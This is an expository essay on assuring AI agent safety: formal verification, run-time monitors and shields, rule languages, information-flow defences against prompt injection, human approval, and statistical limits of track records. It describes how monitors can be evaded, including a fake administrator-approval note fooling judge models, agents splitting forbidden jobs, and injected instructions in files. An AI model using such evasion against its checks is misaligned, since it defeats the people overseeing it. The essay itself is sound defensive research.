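*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concluded that formal and quantitative verification cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave with current models and methods. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark helped plan the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it. All four had also worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, so the conclusion came partly from the proposal's own supporters. The document still recommended more research, including proofs about code that AI writes and about measures to contain AI.

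Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple ran a research programme, was due to run the largest test of the proposal. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described plans for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million.

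In late 2025, the agency cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. The agency later dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus.

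Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons in the May 2026 thesis. AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected, so she and her colleagues moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. A timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely, so they turned to making society more resilient. ARIA adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make risky AI openly available.

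These reasons concern timing and politics. The change is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work, because the agency did not report that it had built one and seen it fail. But it means one of the best-funded attempts to find out will no longer test them as planned.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now aims to verify what AI produces, such as software and hardware designs. From 4 September 2026, a later version of *Safeguarded AI* invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checkable proofs. Each team will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the results.

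There is good evidence that proofs can deliver this kind of security. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The obstacle was that verifying a system took human labour, and the amount grew quickly with the system's size. AI may now be able to do much of this work.

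If AI writes both the software and the proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake there can make a correct proof worthless. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. She also points out that anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to think it applies to the version of the system they have.

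Verifying what AI produces could still help a person who wants to delegate. The owner of the disk could ask a language model to write a short cleaning program instead of letting it delete files itself. A checker would try to prove that the program never removes or empties a file that has no good copy on tape, and she would run the program only if the proof succeeded. Nobody would need to verify the language model. But the proof would cover only the cleaning program, so the model must have no other way to change her files.

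## Can limits enforced while an agent runs guarantee its conduct?

A verified cleaning program protects its owner's files only if the language model that wrote it has no other way to reach them. Run-time enforcement can block those other ways by having a separate program, the checker, inspect each action the agent proposes and stop any that a rule forbids, so nobody has to analyse the agent itself. Such limits can guarantee that an agent will not do certain things, however badly it reasons, but not that it will do anything worthwhile.

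### How the check works

The agent has no direct access to the files. It can only propose actions, and each proposal goes through the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting paper.tex.
2. The checker compares the proposal with its rule and with its record of earlier actions.
3. The checker allows the action, replaces it with another or blocks it.
4. The checker records what happened and waits for the next proposal.

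Suppose the checker has one rule, which is that the disk-cleaning agent must never delete a file without a confirmed backup. A backup counts as confirmed if the checker has read the tape and found a copy identical to the file now on disk. Three proposals might go as follows.

| Proposed action | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old-mail.zip | An identical copy on tape | Allow |
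| Delete paper.tex | No copy on tape, but room for one | Replace with "copy paper.tex to tape" |
| Delete thesis.tex | A tape copy from March, older than the file, and no room for a new one | Block |

The agent can propose deleting paper.tex again later, and the checker will allow it once it has confirmed the copy.

At the start, the agent has deleted no unprotected file. The checker allows only steps that keep this true, so it remains true however many steps the agent takes. This doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds whether the agent is brilliant, confused or tricked by an attacker. Weld and Etzioni's planner applied a similar rule while drawing up its plan, but the checker applies it just before the deletion, when it can inspect the actual tape.

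The guarantee depends on several conditions, most of which *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out. The checker must see every relevant action and be able to stop the agent, and the agent must not be able to alter the checker or its record. The checker must also be correct. Because it can be far smaller than the agent, it is a good candidate for formal verification, and *Tether* (2026) presents a verified checker that tracks an agent's earlier actions. In 2026, agents' isolation failed where developers had assumed it would hold, so an owner should ask for evidence that the isolation works.

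Detecting every relevant action is hard. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the rule's author has identified every way to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Likewise, an agent can destroy a paper without the delete command, by emptying the file, saving another file over it or running a script that does either. A checker that searches commands for "rm" will miss all of these, but one that controls the operating system's file operations can catch them, because every command and script has to use those operations to change a file.

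### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a program and stops it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if, whenever a run *σ* breaks it,

there is some step *i* such that every run that begins with the first *i* steps of *σ* also breaks it.

In other words, each violation happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can correct it. "Never delete a file without a backup" meets this definition because the violation occurs at deletion. "Eventually free 20 gigabytes" does not, because the agent might still free the space however long it has done nothing, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Basin et al. (2012) restate the result as two requirements: the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a run that does.

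Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can then stop without delivering. Setting a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Deliver within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a delay of 61 seconds violates it irreversibly, but no monitor can stop time from passing. A monitor could enforce "deliver within 60 steps" by halting the seller before the sixtieth step, which would comply with the rule even though the customer received nothing.

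*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. A monitor that can delay actions could enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by queuing each payment until its confirmation arrives. But a monitor that must decide at once, when the money cannot be recalled, must either risk an unconfirmed payment or block one that would have been confirmed. Ray proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule without interfering with compliant runs only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can compute whether each step complies with it.

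An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule that a monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce. Enforcement can therefore keep an agent within bounds, but can't make it useful or wise. The disk agent would break no rule if it kept ten years of error logs and deleted the photographs its owner looks at every evening, as long as the photographs were on tape.

### Shields that look ahead

Blocking the last step before a disaster can be too late, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Its "shield" forbids any action that could lead to a state from which harm might become unavoidable.

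One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Within these limits, the learning program can look for the most energy-efficient way to run the tank.

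Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by treating the task as a game between the controller and its surroundings. An algorithm finds the states from which the surroundings could force a violation of the rule whatever the controller did, and the shield blocks every action that might lead to such a state. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose and replace only unsafe choices. They prove that the shield enforces the rule and blocks no more than it must, given the behaviour that the model of the surroundings allows.

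In simulation, a car that learned without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the shielded car never crashed. Shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment, and the reported times to compute a shield were 2 seconds or less. But someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, the tank might overflow despite the shield. Four facts about flow rates and capacity are enough to model a tank, but nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent might do with a computer and an internet connection.

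### Rule languages for language-model agents

Designers of checks for language-model agents mostly let users write rules about particular actions. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The backup rule could look like this:

```
rule @keep_unprotected_files
trigger delete
check !has_confirmed_backup
enforce stop
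end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of stopping the agent, the rule can trigger a question to the user, a prepared action such as copying the file, or a prompt for the language model to reconsider its plan. The choice affects the guarantee, because a rule that lets the model reconsider and then decide for itself is advice rather than a limit.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated homes. Checking took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, about 96 per cent of what they flagged was hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. The checker can't enforce a missing rule, so the difficulty of writing the rules is likely to limit safety more than the difficulty of running them.

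Other systems use language models in places where a mistake can weaken the check:

- *Progent* (2025) describes a system that can have a model set an agent's permissions from the user's request and revise them during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead it to loosen those permissions.
- *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the code of each rule, but a language model supplies the facts to which the code applies. If the model misreads a log and reports that paper.tex has a backup, the verified code will allow the deletion.

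An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that its rules allow individually. The disk agent might copy a paper to tape, delete the original and a week later erase the tape to make room. A rule about deleting files from the disk does not cover erasing the tape. Similarly, a limit of $1,000 per transfer does not prevent fifty transfers of $900.

The remedy is to write rules about the whole run. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences supplied with agents are mostly rule-based, and making them take earlier events into account can require a lot of custom code. *VIGIL* (2026) offers a language for rules about the order of actions over a whole run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one that also tracks which events led to which across several agents, so that two agents cannot evade a rule by splitting a forbidden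 job between them. But these rules depend on an accurate record, and an attacker may be able to write to it. If the backup rule accepted any message saying "copy confirmed", a downloaded file containing those words might get a thesis deleted.

Rules can also fail when they don't account for context. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to send $100 to his son Bob, and a rule that requires confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. The rule catches a transfer to a new employee also called Bob, but not an unintended $10,000 transfer to the son. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that agents that learn need checks during operation because nobody can foresee everything they will encounter. But she also cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using such checks.

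### Rules that need judgement

A program can reliably compare two files or add up payments. It cannot reliably decide whether an e-mail contains private information, so a rule about private information has to rely on a judge, usually another language model. Ray shows how much this weakens the guarantee. If the judge misses a fraction *β* of violations, its errors are independent and the agent attempts *H* forbidden actions, the chance that at least one gets through is

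1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

A judge that misses 1 violation in 100 will let at least one through in about 63 per cent of runs with 100 attempts.

A stricter checker misses fewer harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones. Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 test episodes in which an attacker tried to divert it. Without a checker, 4.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4 per cent of its tasks. A strict checker reduced successful attacks to 0.4 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and task completion fell to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient checker blocked 12 per cent of actions and reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

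In a rerun of 389 paired cases, the strict checker prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. A blocked agent tries something else, which may be worse, so developers can't predict a checker's effect just by applying it to recordings of an agent that ran without one. Judges can also be manipulated. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

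Blocking some of an agent's actions can help it finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports higher task success with checks on a test that scored the final state of the records, because the checks prevented errors that would have silently and irreversibly corrupted them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Whether a check is worthwhile seems to depend on how often the agent would otherwise make mistakes it could not correct.

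### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A downloaded file might contain the sentence "The owner no longer needs anything in this folder", and a disk agent might act on it. Information-flow control can prevent this by tracking where data came from and restricting what it can influence.

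A monitor cannot detect from a single run whether one piece of information has influenced another, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the first piece had been different. Schneider noted that monitors therefore have to enforce a stricter rule than the one people want, one that also forbids some harmless runs.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Once the agent's working text includes anything untrusted, the checker blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores untrusted data under a name, and the model that plans the actions receives only the name. The planning model can then forward an e-mail without reading it. If the plan depends on what the e-mail contains,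 a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers a narrow question, such as whether it asks for a meeting, because a yes or no leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. None succeeded against the same agent with checks, or against FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when not under attack.

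| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Performance on the banking tasks fell partly because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule is meant to prevent. The model's mistakes also caused some of the loss. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent, so newer models would probably lose less.

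In the test that produced the perfect security score, Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has no list of attacks in advance and would have to guess which sources an attacker might use. Even with correct labels, an attacker can corrupt the content of a summary, though not what the agent does with it.

*SPA* (2026) reports similar results for an agent that plans before it acts. Only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without information-flow checks and none succeeded with them, but the checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent. Even if attackers targeted every task, the agent would lose about 57 completed tasks for each attack prevented. A bank might accept that loss in its payment system, but hardly anyone would accept it for sorting newsletters.

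Several designs try to reduce the loss. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), separates the instructions that control the agent from the data it handles, according to *APPA* (2026). APPA itself lets an agent open a side branch to read untrusted material, so that the main task can continue. It completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes, though the tests differed from those used for FIDES. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss. Designers can also specify when untrusted data may influence a protected decision, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls endorsement. Each such exception gives the rule's author another chance to make a mistake.

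### Spending limits, allow-lists and undo

Some of the most dependable limits are also the simplest. Ray's example of a spending limit allows a transfer of *v* dollars only if

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *s* is the amount the agent has already sent to that recipient today and *c* is the daily cap. The checker needs only a running total and a clock that the agent cannot change, and it can enforce the cap without any judgement about why the agent wants to pay. An attacker with fifty accounts could still collect fifty times the cap, so the owner needs a limit on total spending too.

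An allow-list specifies the actions an agent may take and blocks all others. It is safer than a list of forbidden actions because it blocks harmful actions that nobody thought of, but it also blocks useful ones. Many firms use a very short allow-list that only lets agents read.

Another approach is to make mistakes reversible. The checker can replace every deletion with a move to an archive, without having to judge which files are valuable. At the earlier figures, this raises the acceptable chance of error from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10. But an archive on the same disk frees no space, so it has to be somewhere else, and the owner will eventually want to empty it. If the archive keeps files for 30 days, she will probably notice a missing thesis in time, but she may not miss a tax record until the following year.

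Some actions cannot be undone. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts looking up the weather, where an error does little harm, with a blockchain payment, which is final. Programmable wallets can put access rules in the account itself, outside the agent. An owner can also delay a payment or an e-mail for an hour to leave time to cancel it. But disclosure cannot be reversed once a stranger has read a confidential file, so limits on disclosure have to work before the agent shares it.

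### Asking a person

When no rule can settle whether an action is acceptable, the checker can refer it to the owner. This adds context that the rules lack, but it works only if she reads the request. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated prompts can cause "confirmation fatigue", and *APPA* makes the same point about mandatory approvals, but neither paper measured it. The best evidence is a survey by Wu and colleagues, in which most developers reported often approving some kinds of action without close review.

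A rule that says "no deletion without approval" still holds if the owner approves every request without reading it, but it no longer protects her files.

Unreliable judges make fatigue worse. If Ray's strict checker had requested approval instead of blocking actions, a person would have had to review nearly four out of every five. Approval is more likely to work if the checker handles clear cases automatically and prompts the disk's owner only about files that have no copy. It could also archive those files and prompt her only before emptying the archive.

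## How much assurance can tests and a track record give?

A rule can stop the disk-cleaning agent from deleting a file that has no backup, but it can't identify the files the owner will miss. Where no rule applies, she has to judge the agent by how it has behaved so far. This evidence can support a claim of a moderately low failure rate under conditions like those already tried, but not the very low rates needed when a failure could kill people or when millions of people use the same agent. The evidence is weaker if the agent changes, comes under attack or behaves differently during tests.

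### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent destroys an irreplaceable file with probability *p* on each task, and what happens on one task has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the *p* that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

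(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what was known about the agent beforehand.

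| Tasks without a loss | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | about 1 in 5 |
| 100 | about 1 in 34 |
| 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A $20 saving outweighs the risk of a $50,000 loss only if the loss happens in fewer than 1 in 2,500 tasks. To show that the rate is that low, the owner needs about 7,500 tasks without a loss. If she cleans her disk once a month, collecting them herself would take 625 years. A developer could run them on disposable copies of disks in a few days. If one test run destroys a file, the developer needs about 11,900 tasks to support the same claim, and if two do, about 15,700.

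An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the standard, failing on average once in 2,500 tasks, would complete 7,500 tasks without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. One that fails on average once in 25,000 tasks would pass about 74 per cent of the time.

Passing a test gives a vendor less assurance than it gives a single owner. An agent that destroys irreplaceable files once in 2,500 tasks would do so 4,000 times in ten million tasks. Those losses would total $200 million, the same amount the agent would save at $20 a task. Each owner's expected savings would equal their expected loss, but it is hard to imagine the product surviving 4,000 ruined customers. To support a rate of no more than one loss in ten million tasks, the vendor would need 30 million tasks without a loss.

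### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before software agents were sold. The best-known requirement for the critical systems of a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

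They also worked out what a clean record should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

If a tester has no strong prior belief about a program's reliability, a program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again. For even odds of a billion more hours, the tester must first see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. In another example, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must have more or less believed before the test that it would run that long.

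Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Seeing even one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Their paper considers two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and predict future reliability from the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data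 from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another way to gain assurance is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The same may be true of language models that check each other's work. Two models that each miss 1 dangerous deletion in 100 will both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but models trained on similar text may well misread the same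 log.

Butler and Finelli found that testing can work for a system that acts rarely and can be tested much faster than it operates. If the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet their target. Disk cleaning is also infrequent, so a developer could feasibly test 7,500 tasks, but simulating a whole cleaning job takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

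### How many miles make a driverless car safe?

Driverless cars are the best test so far of what a track record can establish, because their developers have collected more evidence than those of almost any other autonomous system. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

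| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

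The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same 3 ÷ *n* limit. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years for 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars enough before release to establish how often the cars would kill people. They recommended simulation and pilot schemes, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

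Since then Waymo has driven many miles carrying passengers. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the study's headline results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

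The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. Allowing only for chance in that number, the true reduction is probably between about 60 and 76 per cent. The cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

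The newest figures are Waymo's own. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

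At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record without any deaths would barely show that Waymo was no worse. The record does include a death from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing car hit him, according to *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

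Critics mostly attack the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) argues that they set too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic braking.

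An analysis of insurance claims partly answers this second objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety equipment. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. But drivers of the newest cars can still be drunk or distracted, so it remains unclear how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

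Waymo also raises its estimate of human injury crashes by 32 per cent, because people don't report all of theirs. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Infobae reports a better criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says such totals can obscure unusual cases. A car can have a low average crash rate and still handle some rare situation very badly.

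Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' vehicles are. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Tests can show that a system is dangerous much faster than they can show that one is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

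Software agents have no safety record comparable to that of cars. Police, insurers and regulators all record car crashes, and crash rates can be compared per mile. An owner whose agent deletes a thesis doesn't have to report it to anyone, and no agency counts the tasks that agents complete successfully.

### Trying every path through an agent

Testers might instead try to examine everything an agent could do. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) describes an agent system for a steelworks that did very well in every test. Its developers still thought they would have to test every steel recipe with every arrangement of cooling boxes before releasing it. Winikoff reports that the lack of good ways to gain assurance was a significant obstacle to industry's use of agents, which supports Weld and Etzioni's forecast in at least one industry.

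In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014), Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield later counted the possible executions of belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has several plans for each goal, and a plan can set further goals. One of their small examples has two plans for each goal, two sub-goals in each plan and three levels of goals, which makes 62 actions. If no plan fails, the agent can succeed in 128 ways.

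But a useful agent tries another plan when one fails. If compressing old files doesn't free enough space, it might archive some. With this ability, the same small agent has about 6 trillion ways to succeed and 18 trillion ways to fail. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than nine months. With three plans and three sub-goals instead of two, the agent has more than 10¹⁰⁷ ways to succeed.

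These numbers rule out exhaustive testing, but not sampling. The 3 ÷ *n* limit is the same however many paths an agent has, provided the tests select paths as often as real use would. Testers can also accept less than complete coverage. In a 2017 paper, Winikoff considered requiring only that the tests use each branch of the program at least once, which takes far fewer tests. An agent based on a language model has no such list of plans, so its testers must rely on sampling.

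### A success rate is not a safety rate

Most tests of language-model agents measure how often they complete a task, but an agent that completes more tasks can still do more harm. Suppose one disk-management agent succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and leaves the disk untouched on the rest. Another succeeds on 99 per cent, but on 1 task in 200 it destroys $50,000 worth of files. If each completed task saves $20 of the owner's time, the first agent saves an average of $19 per task and the second saves $19.80, but the second also destroys an average of $250 worth of files per task.

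A harmful action can pass a test. In Weld and Etzioni's story, an agent deletes its owner's papers, and a tester who checked only disk use would have given it a perfect score. To measure safety, the tester also has to compare everything on the disk before and after the run.

The research organisation METR has shown that an agent's apparent ability depends strongly on the reliability required. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts this 50 per cent time horizon at 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

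The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2025, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27-minute tasks with an 80 per cent success rate. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the comparison still shows that a single figure can mislead.

METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a failure rate of 1 in 2,500 gives a time horizon of less than a thirtieth of a second. That figure isn't meant literally, because METR had no data anywhere near that level of reliability and most of the failures it counts are harmless. But it shows that a time horizon is almost no help in deciding whether to let an agent delete files.

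### Predicting failures that tests have not produced

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they estimate the probability of a harmful response to each test request, even if the model hardly ever gives one. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows, and extend the trend to the much larger number expected in use. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

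A developer could do something similar with the disk agent. The chance that the agent selects a protected file might be negligible on most test disks, 1 in 1,000 on a few, and 1 in 50 on one. The developer could use the pattern among the worst test disks to estimate how high the chance is likely to be on the worst of a million customers' disks.

This gives more information than a count of zero losses, but it relies on extrapolation. The earlier pattern can't predict a failure unlike anything in the test, such as one caused by a new kind of backup software. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to predicting very high reliability from a trend.

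### Tasks that repeat each other

The 3 ÷ *n* limit is valid only if each task provides independent evidence. Suppose a developer reaches 7,500 tasks by running 50 test disks 150 times each. If the agent fails only on disks with an unusual feature, and none of the 50 has it, the repeats add no evidence and the limit is 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent.

Usually repeats add something. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

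effective number of tasks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per disk and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same disk. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 7,500 runs are equivalent to about 470 independent ones, and they support a failure rate of about 1 in 157.

There is good evidence that agents' failures cluster in this way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, to measure how often an agent completes the same task several times in a row. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25 per cent on all eight of eight attempts. If its failures had been independent and spread evenly over the tasks, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent. So it could do some tasks dependably, while its success on others varied from run to run.

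More recent work suggests that consistency has improved slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Pranav V and colleagues note that consistency across runs gets less attention than correctness or transparency in discussions of trust in coding agents.

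The remedy is to test the agent on many different tasks, run each task several times and report the results for each one separately. This works well when tasks are easy to create. But if a developer generates thousands of test disks with one program, they may all lack the same awkward feature, and this method won't reveal the gap.

### Test tasks unlike the real ones

A track record applies only to the conditions that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. For example, in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although the cars had a long record on city streets.

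An average can also hide how little evidence there is about a particular kind of customer. Suppose 1 test disk in 100 has a folder that synchronises with other computers, so that deleting a file there deletes it everywhere. A clean record over 7,500 tasks includes only 75 such disks. For owners of such disks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4 per cent, a hundred times the limit for customers as a whole.

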